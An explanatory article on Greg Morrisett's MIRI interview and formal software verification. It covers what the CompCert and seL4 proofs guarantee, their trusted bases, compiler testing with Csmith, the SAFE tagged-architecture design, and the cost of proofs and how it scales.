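# Greg Morrisett's MIRI interview and the practical limits of formal verification

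## What did Greg Morrisett tell MIRI, and why was he asked?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing checks only some of them. The two best-known formally verified programs are CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

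The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was interested in such proofs as a possible way to make powerful AI systems safe. In 2013 and 2014 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed several people who worked on highly reliable software, including Greg Morrisett, then a professor of computer science at Harvard. MIRI published the interview, *Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems*, on 5 November 2013, though some descriptions place it in 2014.

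### Proofs about programs

Specifications are hard to write, and a program proved to meet its specification can still be useless if the specification leaves something out. Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, uses sorting as an example on the blog microkerneldude. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order, to be as long as the input, and to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that turned the list 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 could meet all three requirements and still be wrong. The specification also needs to require that each number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Heiser doesn't try to write that condition down even semi-formally, because he expects to get it wrong.

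People who verify software usually write their proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, where a small kernel checks each step. Others still need to read the specification, but they don't need to read the proof or trust the person who wrote it.

A compiler translates what programmers write into the instructions that a processor executes. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, even if the original was proved correct. In *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, Regehr writes that a verified compiler requires a mathematical description of the source language, another of the target language, and a machine-checkable proof that the compiler translates every source program correctly.

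The kernel of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) has full control of the hardware, so a flaw there can undo every protection built on top of it. A microkernel contains only the few functions that need this control. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of the seL4 microkernel, told Muehlhauser that it has on the order of 10,000 lines of C, compared with a few million for Linux. seL4 handles threads and their scheduling, virtual memory, interrupts, message passing and access control. Device drivers, file systems, graphics and network code run outside it as ordinary programs.

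That arrangement limits the damage from a fault, because the microkernel isolates the programs outside it from one another, but the microkernel itself can still be flawed. In *seL4*, Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, all commercial systems built around microkernels. However, a program of 10,000 lines, unlike one of several million, is small enough for people to prove things about.

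Every proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof's guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It normally includes the hardware, the specification and the checker inside the proof assistant. Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked with Morrisett, gave an example to Muehlhauser (2014) in *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*. A proof about an operating system may assume that the processor behaves correctly, but an attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to make it misbehave with a hair dryer.

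### MIRI's interviews

MIRI's long-term aim was "Friendly AI", its term for very capable AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. It thought proofs would have to play a part, but it did not expect them to provide certainty. In its October 2013 newsletter, a few weeks before the Morrisett interview, MIRI (2013) told supporters that "provable safety" should not suggest a 100% guarantee, only more confidence than one could otherwise have, all else equal. Its slogan was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and it added that an unproved system definitely wouldn't. Plenty of unproved software works well enough, so this second claim is plausible only for systems where even one bad failure is unacceptable.

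People who wrote proofs could help answer how far proofs could be extended, and so could engineers who had to make dangerous systems safe by other means. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) lists conversations with Bob Constable on correct-by-construction programming (developing a program and the proof of its correctness together), John Ridgway on safety-critical systems, and Armando Tacchella on safety in future AI systems. MIRI also interviewed Kathleen Fisher, a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

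Muehlhauser's questions to Klein suggest what he wanted to learn. He asked whether, if formal methods could one day handle programs 10,000 times bigger than seL4, human engineers would understand the result any better than they would understand a statistical model of similar complexity. He called this quality "transparency". He also asked how anyone could assure the safety of autonomous machines in surroundings their designers cannot model in advance, and what the promising next steps were towards high-assurance AI. On the last point, Klein said researchers had no very good solutions yet and were "still struggling to build simpler systems properly".

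Muehlhauser asked Pierce about an objection he had heard from sceptics, that many security holes exist because nobody understood the threat well enough to write it into the requirements, and that a proof against those requirements will not find them. Pierce accepted this but still expected a verified system to be more secure, other things being equal, because writing a formal specification forces someone to think carefully about at least some of the properties the system should have. Specifications also contain mistakes, and carrying out the proof tends to expose them.

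Morrisett belonged in this group because he helped design SAFE, an attempt to build a secure computer from scratch, with proofs as part of the design. A search for the interview found its title, date and opening biography but not its full text. The safest account of what he discussed is therefore Muehlhauser's from May 2014, which mentions the SAFE project and computer security in general. It includes no opinion of Morrisett's on CompCert, seL4 or AI, and there is no good reason to attribute one to him. He had, however, been publishing his views on why software is insecure for years.

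### Morrisett's diagnosis

Morrisett earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1995, with a thesis called *Compiling with Types*, and taught at Cornell before he moved to Harvard. His field is programming languages, and from early on he wanted systems that were both robust and fast. At Harvard he led the work on RockSalt, which could improve the security of popular web and mobile applications, according to Harvard Magazine's *Playing Nice in the Sandbox*. He returned to Cornell in 2015 and became dean of Cornell Tech in New York in 2019.

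He also knew the industry's problems first-hand. He spent nine months at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, working on tools for finding security flaws in production code, according to *PECASE* (Morrisett, 2007), the final report on a US Air Force research grant. He also sat on an academic board that advised Microsoft on security and privacy.

In the same report, Morrisett traced the problem to C and C++, the languages programmers had used to write the operating systems, device drivers, network software, servers and databases that everything else depends on. These languages let a program treat any stretch of memory as any kind of data. In particular, C does not check whether a program writing to an array, a row of memory cells, has run past the end of it. An attacker who sends more data than the programmer made room for can overwrite adjacent memory and, in bad cases,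 take over the machine. Morrisett reported that over half of the successful attacks recorded by the Computer Emergency Response Team, a body that tracks security incidents, involved such buffer overruns. The Code Red and Blaster worms were among these attacks.

Type-safe languages such as Java prevent this by checking array bounds and allowing an operation only on the kind of data for which it makes sense. The first reason Morrisett gave for not rewriting the infrastructure in one of them was money. Windows Vista had more than 60 million lines of code, much of it inherited from Windows XP, which had grown out of Windows NT. Microsoft could not afford to rewrite fifteen years of accumulated work.

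His other answer was that the money would not have been enough. The mechanisms that made the languages of the time safe also kept programmers from getting high performance out of limited resources, working with existing code, controlling memory and devices directly, or predicting how much time or space a program would need. Someone writing a device driver needs to do most of these things. On the small benchmarks in Morrisett's report, Java ran about 650% slower than C. Java also relied on C, an unsafe language, for its run-time system, garbage collector (the part that reclaims memory a program no longer needs) and much of its library. He concluded that even a team free to start from scratch had no effective safe environment to work in.

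The problem with C that Morrisett described in 2007 is still a main source of vulnerabilities. Wallach (2026) says in a DARPA keynote, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, that roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems exploit memory-safety flaws in C or C++. This isn't comparable with Morrisett's figure, which counted successful attacks and only those that used buffer overruns, so we can't conclude from the two numbers that the problem has grown worse.

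Morrisett discussed why a good programming language matters more than code review on The Silver Bullet Security Podcast, according to the episode's notes. His first remedy was Cyclone, a safe dialect of C that was close enough to the original for programmers to port existing code.

### The SAFE design

With SAFE, he and his colleagues gave up on existing code altogether. DARPA funded the project under its CRASH programme (Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts). Schneier (2012), in *Peter Neumann Profile*, quotes a *New York Times* account of the premise, which was to ask what the computer industry should do differently if it could start over. Pierce (2011), in *CRASH/SAFE*, blamed "legacy requirements", among them complex instruction sets, monolithic operating systems and insecure low-level languages, and offered the choice between a patch and a reboot. The project was large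 for a research prototype, with 40 people by Hrițcu's count in *CRASH/SAFE*, 24 of them in industry and four at Harvard.

Morrisett and twelve co-authors argued for a fresh start in computer design in *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform* (DeHon, Karel and colleagues, 2011), and their reasons are as close as his published work comes to the subject of the interview. They argued that many design decisions made decades earlier were now entrenched in hardware and software. Since then, formal methods had matured enough for a team to specify a full instruction set and prove each layer of software correct on top of the one below. Hardware had also become plentiful, so a processor could devote circuits to security checks, and the operating system could drop complicated features that had once saved resources but now mostly made proofs harder. They accepted that the machine would run slower and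 use more energy than one built for speed.

Pierce gave a further reason when Muehlhauser asked whether engineers could build a complex system first and secure it afterwards. His example was Unison, a program he had helped write that keeps two copies of a set of files in step. Its specification said that every part of the file system must end up either synchronised or unchanged. A user, a crash or a lost connection can stop the program at any time, so the condition has to hold at every moment of a run, and that took extra work in many scattered places. Pierce said that finding all of those places later would have been close to impossible. Most of the colleagues he polled agreed about security in general, but a few suggested the web server Apache and SELinux, a set of access controls added to Linux, as counterexamples.

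SAFE's design centres on tags. Every word of memory carries a second, hidden word, its tag, which can record the word's type, where it came from and who may use it. Suppose a program adds two numbers, one of which is Alice's secret. While the processor does the addition, it sends the tags of both numbers, the instruction and the program counter (the processor's current place in the program) to a separate unit, which looks for a matching rule in a small, fast store. The rule determines whether the addition is allowed and what tag the sum gets, which here would mark it as Alice's secret too. If the store has no matching rule, software works one out from the current security policy and adds it. Usually the rule is already there, and the check adds no delay.

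In older tagged machines, each tag was a few bits with a fixed meaning. A SAFE tag is as big as a pointer (a memory address), so it can refer to a data structure of any size, and programmers decide what it means.

Similarly, only one privileged part of the system can create pointers. Each pointer carries the limits of the block of memory it refers to, and the hardware checks those limits whenever a program uses the pointer. If the hardware works as designed, this prevents buffer overruns, the attack at the top of Morrisett's list in 2007. A program also can't make up a pointer to another program's data, so programs that shouldn't have access to each other's data can still share one memory space. This let the designers leave out virtual memory, which had taken up a significant part of the proof effort for seL4.

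Most software for SAFE was to be written in a new language, Breeze, and the lowest layer in Tempest, a minimal subset of Breeze. Breeze tracks the flow of information, even when no data is copied. For example, if a program writes "yes" to a public file whenever a secret bit is 1, the file reveals the bit. The designers wanted noninterference, which means that if two runs of a program differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs must be the same.

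DeHon and colleagues acknowledged that their version of noninterference does not rule out leaks through timing, or through one process detecting that another has terminated. They therefore added access checks, which keep untrusted code from reading secrets in the first place. They also acknowledged that they had no general solution for declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. Any realistic system must sometimes do this, but strict noninterference forbids it.

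The operating system was meant to have no single all-powerful part. A conventional kernel can do anything, so anyone who subverts it controls the machine. *SAFE* (Chiricescu, DeHon and colleagues, 2013), an overview that Morrisett also co-wrote, for a conference held the week after MIRI published the interview, calls the alternative a "zero kernel" system. SAFE divides privilege with mechanisms such as the gate, a function that runs with the authority of whoever created it. For example, Alice can hand Bob a gate that encrypts her data and then releases it, which gives him the power to publish only the encrypted version.

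"Zero" was something of an overstatement, at least at that stage. Pierce told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the garbage collector and the code that fills the rule store were still highly privileged. The team aimed to make this privileged code much smaller than even a microkernel and to confine the rest to compartments with limited powers, but had not yet shown that it could.

SAFE answers only some of the objections of 2007. Tags and bounds checks in hardware address much of the performance problem, and Tempest gave systems programmers a safe language. A program's use of time and memory is no easier to predict when a garbage collector manages storage. Morrisett's point about the expense of rewriting existing software still stands, because the project set compatibility aside from the start.

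DeHon and colleagues counted seL4 as a success but called verifying entire operating systems daunting. They planned to prove only a limited set of security properties, and only for the Tempest compiler and the thin layer of software directly above the hardware. They assumed that the processor was built correctly and had not been tampered with, and that programs running above that layer might be buggy or malicious. Even this limited plan was too much for a small verification team.

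## What do the proofs of CompCert and seL4 guarantee?

A compiler for arithmetic is small enough to prove correct in a few lines, and the proof has the same basic shape as CompCert's.

The source language has whole numbers, addition and multiplication. The target is a stack machine, which keeps its numbers in a pile and works only on the top of the pile. The instruction "push n" puts n on top. "Add" takes the top two numbers off and puts back their sum, and "multiply" puts back their product. To compile a number n, the compiler emits "push n". To compile a + b, it emits the code for a, then the code for b, then "add", and it handles multiplication the same way. The expression 2 + (3 × 4) becomes five instructions:

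| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| push 2 | 2 |
| push 3 | 3, 2 |
| push 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| multiply | 12, 2 |
| add | 14 |

The theorem is that for every expression e and starting stack s, running the compiled code for e pushes the value of e onto s and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged.

The proof uses induction. It covers single numbers first, then larger expressions, assuming the theorem holds for their parts. The theorem holds for a single number n because "push n" puts n on top of the stack. For a + b, let A and B be the values of a and b. After the code for a runs, the stack is A on top of s. The theorem holds for b with any starting stack, including this one, so after the code for b runs, the stack is B, then A, then s. "Add" replaces B and A with A + B, the value of a + b. If the theorem covered only an empty starting stack, it wouldn't apply to b's code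 here, which starts with A already on the stack.

Now suppose someone adds subtraction, and the machine's "subtract" takes the top number minus the one below it. The code for a − b then computes B − A. A test on 4 − 4 would still pass, but the proof requires B − A to equal A − B for all values. This is false unless A and B are equal, so a proof assistant would not accept the proof.

An error in the proof assistant's description of the machine is worse. If the machine computes B − A but the description has A − B, the proof still succeeds and the compiled code is wrong.

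### CompCert's theorem

According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first published proof of this kind dates from 1967 and covers arithmetic on a stack machine. In 2008, Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute INRIA first released CompCert, which extends the idea to a compiler for most of C.

Its theorem concerns observable behaviour. This includes whether the program ends, runs forever or goes wrong, and the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Running time and memory use don't count. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes S ⇓ B for "program S can execute with behaviour B". If CompCert compiles a source program S to code C without reporting an error, then

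S safe ⇒ (for every B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B).

The source program S is "safe" if no possible run of it has undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for operations to which it gives no meaning, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Semantic preservation means that if S is safe, the compiled code can do only what S could have done.

The inclusion holds in only one direction because C often leaves the order of evaluation unspecified. A source program may therefore have several correct behaviours, and the compiler may pick one.

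The safety condition lets the compiler optimise, for example by deleting a division whose result the program never uses, even if the division would have crashed it. But the condition also means that CompCert guarantees nothing about a program with a buffer overrun. CompCert therefore doesn't fix the weakness of C that Morrisett complained of, but people who have proved a property of their source program, including the absence of overruns, can rely on that property in the compiled code.

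A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. Leroy treats this as a question of quality, for testing to settle.

The compiler works in passes, each of which translates the program from one intermediate language into the next. The CompCert team wrote 13 proofs, one per pass. If each pass preserves behaviour in the sense above, so does the whole sequence. The drawback is that every intermediate language needs its own exact mathematical definition.

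Most of the work in proving a pass correct is finding the right relation between the program's state before translation and its state afterwards. The proof then shows that whenever the original program takes a step, the translated one can take matching steps, with the same inputs and outputs, that keep the two states related. Leroy's example is register allocation. Early passes generate code as if the processor had unlimited registers (the small, fast stores it calculates with), and this pass fits everything into the few that exist. The relation requires the two states to agree only on values that the program may still use. Requiring every value to match at all times would be too strict, because two values could then never share a register, even if the program had finished with one before it needed the other.

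CompCert uses an unproved algorithm to choose registers. A small proved checker then examines the result, and compilation stops if the check fails.

### Testing CompCert against other compilers

The best evidence that such proofs make a practical difference comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which reports a three-year search for compiler bugs using a program called Csmith. Csmith generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums they print of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong, so the testers don't need to know the correct checksum in advance.

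This works only if the C standard gives each program exactly one meaning. Csmith must therefore avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the standard leaves the choice to the compiler. It analyses each program while generating it and adds run-time checks.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 incorrectly, so that the program treated 1 as larger. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

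In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end, which performs optimisations that don't depend on the processor. Seventeen were in the back end, which generates the processor's instructions, and the rest were unclassified. LLVM had 75 in the middle end, 74 in the back end and 10 in the front end, which reads the source. The most common root cause was a faulty safety check that let an optimisation change the program's meaning, which a proof of semantic preservation has to rule out.

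In CompCert, Yang and colleagues found six errors that silently produced wrong code, all in front-end code that the proof did not cover. In one case, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has room for a 16-bit number, but CompCert's formal description set no limit, so for very large stack frames the compiler emitted a number that didn't fit. The processor description was at fault, as with the "subtract" instruction, but here the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary instructions, rejected the code.

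Partly because of these reports, Leroy brought more of the front end into the proof. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the early 2011 development version. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong-code errors.

The proof is a likelier explanation for the difference than CompCert's simplicity. CompCert optimises less than GCC does, which could explain some of the difference. But with optimisation turned off, Csmith still found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM, and TCC, a very simple compiler, was much buggier than either. At the time, Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so CompCert's clean result covers only part of C.

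Later faults also fell outside the proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) details them. After the last proved pass, unproved code expands some pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", into real ones and prints the result as text. One bug made this code print the arguments of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. Another, in the code for copying memory, silently produced wrong programs on four processor families.

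More worryingly, the formal descriptions of several processors omitted some registers that pseudo-instructions overwrite. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in those registers, so no wrong code seems to have resulted. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that someone could have added a common optimisation to the compiler and completed every proof, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

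### seL4's chain of proofs

A compiler's input determines what its output should do, but an operating-system kernel has no such reference, so the seL4 team wrote an abstract specification. It describes everything a user of the kernel can observe, including what happens on errors. The team's proof, completed in 2009, shows that the C code refines this specification, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. For instance, a specification might let the kernel run any ready thread, while the code uses a specific rule to choose one.

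The abstract specification and the C code differed too much to connect with a single proof, so the team put an executable specification between them. It contains the kernel's algorithms, and the team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. One refinement proof connects the abstract specification to the executable one, and a second connects the executable one to the C code. The team wrote the C by hand because Haskell's supporting software was much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify.

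Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that functional correctness alone excludes buffer overflows, code injection, undefined behaviour and system calls that never finish. But functional correctness doesn't make the kernel secure, as the kernel's developers acknowledged in microkerneldude's *Closing the gap* (2013). A kernel could correctly implement a specification that lets any program read any other program's memory.

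The team therefore proved security properties as well. Integrity means that nothing can change data without permission to write it. Confidentiality means that a program cannot, without permission, read another program's memory or work out its contents from what it can observe. Both proofs assume that the system's builder has set up its access rights suitably, which the builder can check for each system in the proof assistant.

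Klein told Muehlhauser that his team proved these properties on the abstract specification, years after the first proof and without looking at the C code. If the code does only what the specification allows, and nothing the specification allows violates integrity, then the code does not violate integrity.

Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows a program to print either 0 or 1. An implementation that prints a secret bit is a valid refinement, because its output is always 0 or 1, but it leaks the secret. Confidentiality therefore has to be stated in a form that refinement preserves.

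Until 2013, seL4's proofs stopped at the C code, so users had to trust GCC to compile it correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proofs from about 9,500 lines of C to 11,736 machine instructions in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They used a detailed formal model of the ARM processor to turn the binary into mathematical functions, converted these and the C code into a common notation, and used automatic solvers to prove that the binary refined the C. This worked for every function in the earlier proof at GCC's first level of optimisation, and for most of the kernel at the second level, which is the usual one for high performance. The first level made system calls 15–20% slower.

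This proof shows that the binary matches the meaning that the earlier proofs gave to this particular C program. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on GCC being correct in general, or on the team having read the C standard correctly. It still holds if the compiler and the earlier proofs share a misreading of C.

### Why the seL4 team did not rely on CompCert

Sewell and colleagues compiled seL4 with CompCert, but found this an unsatisfactory way to connect the two results. CompCert's theorem uses a definition of C written in Rocq, while the seL4 proofs use a different one written in Isabelle. If the two definitions disagree about some construct, a property proved under one may not hold under the other. Proving them equivalent is not straightforward, because Rocq and Isabelle use logics that are not directly compatible. The seL4 proofs also have no single definition of C that covers all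 programs in a convenient form, so someone would have to repeat the equivalence proof for each program.

Kernel developers also break the rules of C on purpose. For example, standard C relies on something else to allocate memory, but the seL4 kernel allocates it itself. CompCert's guarantee covers only programs without undefined behaviour, so it might not cover seL4, even if CompCert would in practice translate the kernel as intended.

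### What remains in the trusted base

The CompCert items in the list below draw on accounts by Leroy and by Monniaux and Boulmé. The seL4 items follow *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) and the later *Provably Trustworthy Systems*.

| | CompCert | seL4, with the binary proof |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that must fit reality | C; the assembly language of each processor | The ARM instruction set; the definitions of the security properties |
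| Software outside the proof | Preprocessing and parts of the front end; expansion of pseudo-instructions; printing; usually the assembler and linker | Hand-written assembly code; boot code; cache management |
| Proof tools | Rocq; the translation of Rocq code into the language OCaml; the OCaml compiler | Isabelle and a second proof assistant, HOL4; the automatic solvers; the import of the binary |
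| Hardware | The processor | The processor, its caches and the devices the kernel uses |
| Outside the theorem | Time and memory use; programs with undefined behaviour | Leaks through timing |

Some of these items are more worrying than others. People have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that a CompCert developer would accidentally trigger one in a way that let a faulty optimisation through and also escaped testing. The errors that have turned up in practice are in the unproved code and in the descriptions of processors.

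The first row omits seL4's abstract specification because the security proofs make it less critical. Murray and Sewell (2013) noted that anyone who relies on the security theorems no longer has to trust the specification. An error in it that violated integrity would have made the integrity proof fail. The specification still has to be right for behaviour that those theorems don't cover.

Testing depends on assumptions too. Klein and colleagues give the example of a kernel that writes wrong data into the tables the processor uses to translate memory addresses. Tests could cover every decision on every path through the code and still miss this fault, because it depends on the data rather than the path.

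### What the two projects cover now

CompCert accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and generates code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its proof was extended to much of the parser in 2014, the type checker in 2015 and bit fields, a C feature for packing data tightly, in 2021. According to CompCert's manual, its code runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC 11 at GCC's first optimisation level on 64-bit ARM. CompCert reached version 3.17 in February 2026. The following month it passed qualification for a flight computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, which for the first time let developers of critical avionics software count their use of CompCert towards certification.

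seL4's proofs apply to particular processors and configurations, and a version that runs on some other chip doesn't inherit them. The 32-bit ARM version was the first with the whole chain, from the security properties down to the binary. In 2017 Klein and colleagues described proofs for 64-bit Intel processors and for a further ARM version as close to completion. Researchers have since built tools for checking binaries on 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*. The original proofs also assumed a single processor core, on which interrupts are off for most of the time that the kernel is running.

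### Threats that nobody specified

The sceptics whom Muehlhauser quoted to Pierce could accept everything above and still object that a proof doesn't cover threats nobody specified. For example, seL4's formal model contains no clock, so a program can learn a secret by measuring how long something takes without violating the confidentiality theorem.

Pierce replied that specifying and proving a system brings mistakes to light. At Muehlhauser's request, he also gave rough security scores based on gut feeling. If a well-engineered, road-tested but unverified system scores 1, he would give a fully verified operating system 8. A finished version of SAFE, with proofs about models of its core mechanisms and random testing of some larger parts, would get perhaps 4. To score above 8, a system would also have to limit the damage when one of the proof's assumptions turned out to be false.

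CompCert's history only partly supports Pierce. A proof exposes an error in a specification when the error blocks a step in the proof, as the reversed subtraction did. The missing 16-bit limit and the forgotten registers didn't block any step, so the proofs succeeded. Csmith's random tests exposed the missing limit. Pierce thought that testing a system against its specification on random inputs could provide much of the benefit of a proof with relatively little effort. But such tests can't expose a fact missing from the specification unless they also run the program on the real machine.

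## How much do such proofs cost, and how does the cost grow?

Proving that seL4's C code meets its specification took about 20 person-years, roughly nine times as much work as designing and writing the kernel. The first version of the whole CompCert compiler, including its proof, took about three person-years. Other published figures for both projects differ from these by a factor of two or more, mostly because they count different things.

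### What the two projects spent

The figures for CompCert range from two to six person-years because the compiler kept growing. The two person-years cover only the 2009 back end, which had about 37,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler itself made up 14% of those lines, and the definitions, theorems and proofs around it were about six times as long. Adding the front end brought the total to 42,000 lines and three person-years. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives 100,000 lines and six person-years for a version that handled almost all of the 1999 C standard and generated code for three processor families.

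Klein et al. (2014) break down the effort of verifying seL4. They tracked most of the later work week by week, but their figures for the original proof are rough estimates.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof connecting the two specifications | 8 |
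| Proof connecting the executable specification to the C code | 3 |
| Total for the verified kernel | 22.7 |
| Later: proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Later: integrity | 0.6 |
| Later: confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Later: proof connecting the C code to the binary | 2 |
| Later: formal description of a system's access rights, with proof | 2 |

By 2009 the team had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered only 7,500 of the lines of C, which makes the ratio closer to 27. In 2017 Klein and colleagues counted more than 600,000 lines of proof for a kernel of about 10,000 lines, a ratio of about 60. The kernel had hardly grown, but the team had proved more properties of it and supported more processors.

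The number of person-years also depends on what is counted. Trustworthy Systems gives 25, including design and implementation. Excluding those leaves about 20, and also excluding the reusable tools leaves 11. Klein et al. expected that a team using the same methods to build and verify a new kernel would need only 6 person-years for the proof and 2 for the kernel.

This prediction probably explains why the seL4 group said in 2014 that verification costs about twice as much as ordinary development, but in 2017 said five times as much. A tool that estimates effort from code size gives 4 person-years for a conventionally built kernel of this length. The 8 person-years predicted for a repeat are twice that estimate, and the 22.7 that the team actually spent are between five and six times the estimate.

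The verified seL4 kernel cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, has seven levels, and an industry rule of thumb for the second highest is $1,000 per line. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, with less assurance. An earlier paper by the group gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which Klein et al. call an embarrassing typo. Even the corrected comparison is only a rough guide, because it sets the developers' own estimate of their costs against a rule of thumb.

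### Where the effort goes

Most of the work of connecting seL4's two specifications went into proving invariants, which are properties that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, every reference that the kernel might follow must point to an object of the expected type. Deleting an object could break this, because the kernel may reuse the object's memory while an old reference still points there. The kernel guards against this with one quick local check. To prove that the check is enough, the team needed a chain of further invariants about where references can exist across the whole system, and had to prove that the kernel preserves those too.

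The team ended up with more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort on this proof. Comparing the two specifications took the other 20%. A UCLA group that worked on verifying a secure version of Unix in the 1970s also concluded that invariants took most of the effort. After five person-years, it had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the implementation proofs.

A kernel takes a lot of work to verify for its size because, in principle, every operation has to preserve every invariant. Doubling both the number of operations and the number of invariants quadruples the number of pairs to consider.

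CompCert's passes depend on one another much less, because each has its own proof. In the early versions, a pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Rocq. A new optimisation mostly adds its own proof to the total, which may be why the effort behind CompCert grew roughly in proportion to its length as it went from 42,000 lines to 100,000.

Both teams also wrote their programs with the proof in mind. Klein told Muehlhauser that verifying code designed without proof in mind costs significantly more. He also thought it was undesirable, because it may be too late to change the design when someone finds a serious problem in a finished product. The seL4 team could still change its design, and it made about 500 changes to the two specifications while connecting them, roughly half to fix bugs and half to make the proof easier.

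The Verisoft-XT project had less of that freedom because it started from an existing product, Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. The project eventually gave up on proving Hyper-V correct and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised program of the same kind.

### What a change costs

A verified program keeps its guarantee only if someone updates the proof whenever the program changes. Klein et al. recorded how much work this took for several changes to seL4.

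| Change | Size of the change | Re-proving |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | A day's work | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months' work | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify because they interfered with so many invariants. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to use some object, and the original design tightly controlled when the kernel could create or delete one. To make replies to messages faster, the developers added a single-use capability that the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes as soon as the receiver uses it. The team then had to prove complicated preconditions for many new paths through the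 code. Some of these preconditions turned out to be false, so the team had to handle special cases or revise invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. All this took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

The effort of re-proving code can also make a verified program slower than it needs to be. Programs on a microkernel interact by passing messages, so the seL4 developers wrote a fast route for them. It took 224 processor cycles before verification. The proof exposed a few defects in corner cases, and fixing them raised the figure to 259. Later tuning reduced it to 227. By 2014 the best unverified version took 188. Klein et al. saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying that version, but the remaining optimisations brought small gains, often on just one generation of processors, and weren't always worth the effort.

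Changes to CompCert could take less work. Moving its back end from PowerPC to ARM processors, including the proof, took about three weeks and changed less than 15% of the development. Verification also removes the need to fix implementation bugs, a common kind of maintenance, because the code provably meets its specification.

### A system ten times larger

The seL4 group also found from its records that the length of the specification for each system call was roughly proportional to the length of the C code, and that the effort a proof took was roughly proportional to the proof's length.

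The published totals fit the second finding fairly well. The proof connecting seL4's specifications comes to about 14,000 lines per person-year, the proof about the C code to 18,000, and the integrity proof to 17,000. CompCert's 2016 figures also give about 17,000, although CompCert uses a different proof assistant and its count may not be strictly comparable.

The length of a proof grows faster than the statement it proves. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results), with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large software proofs. They found a quadratic relationship. If a statement contains s distinct definitions, its proof takes about

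P ≈ c × s² lines,

where c differs widely between projects. A statement with twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long.

Suppose someone wanted to verify a system of about 87,000 lines of C, ten times the size of seL4, as one tightly connected whole. Its specification would be about ten times as long. If the statements to prove also grew tenfold, the proof would be 10² = 100 times as long and take 100 times the effort, so the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 would become 1,100.

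If the designers could divide the same system into ten parts, each the size of seL4, they could prove each part without looking inside the others. At 11 person-years each, the ten proofs would take 110 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts are properly separated and fit together. Klein told Muehlhauser that his team could make little use of such divisions at first, because everything in a microkernel is closely interrelated. He expected larger systems to be easier to divide, partly because they can rely on a kernel to keep their parts separate.

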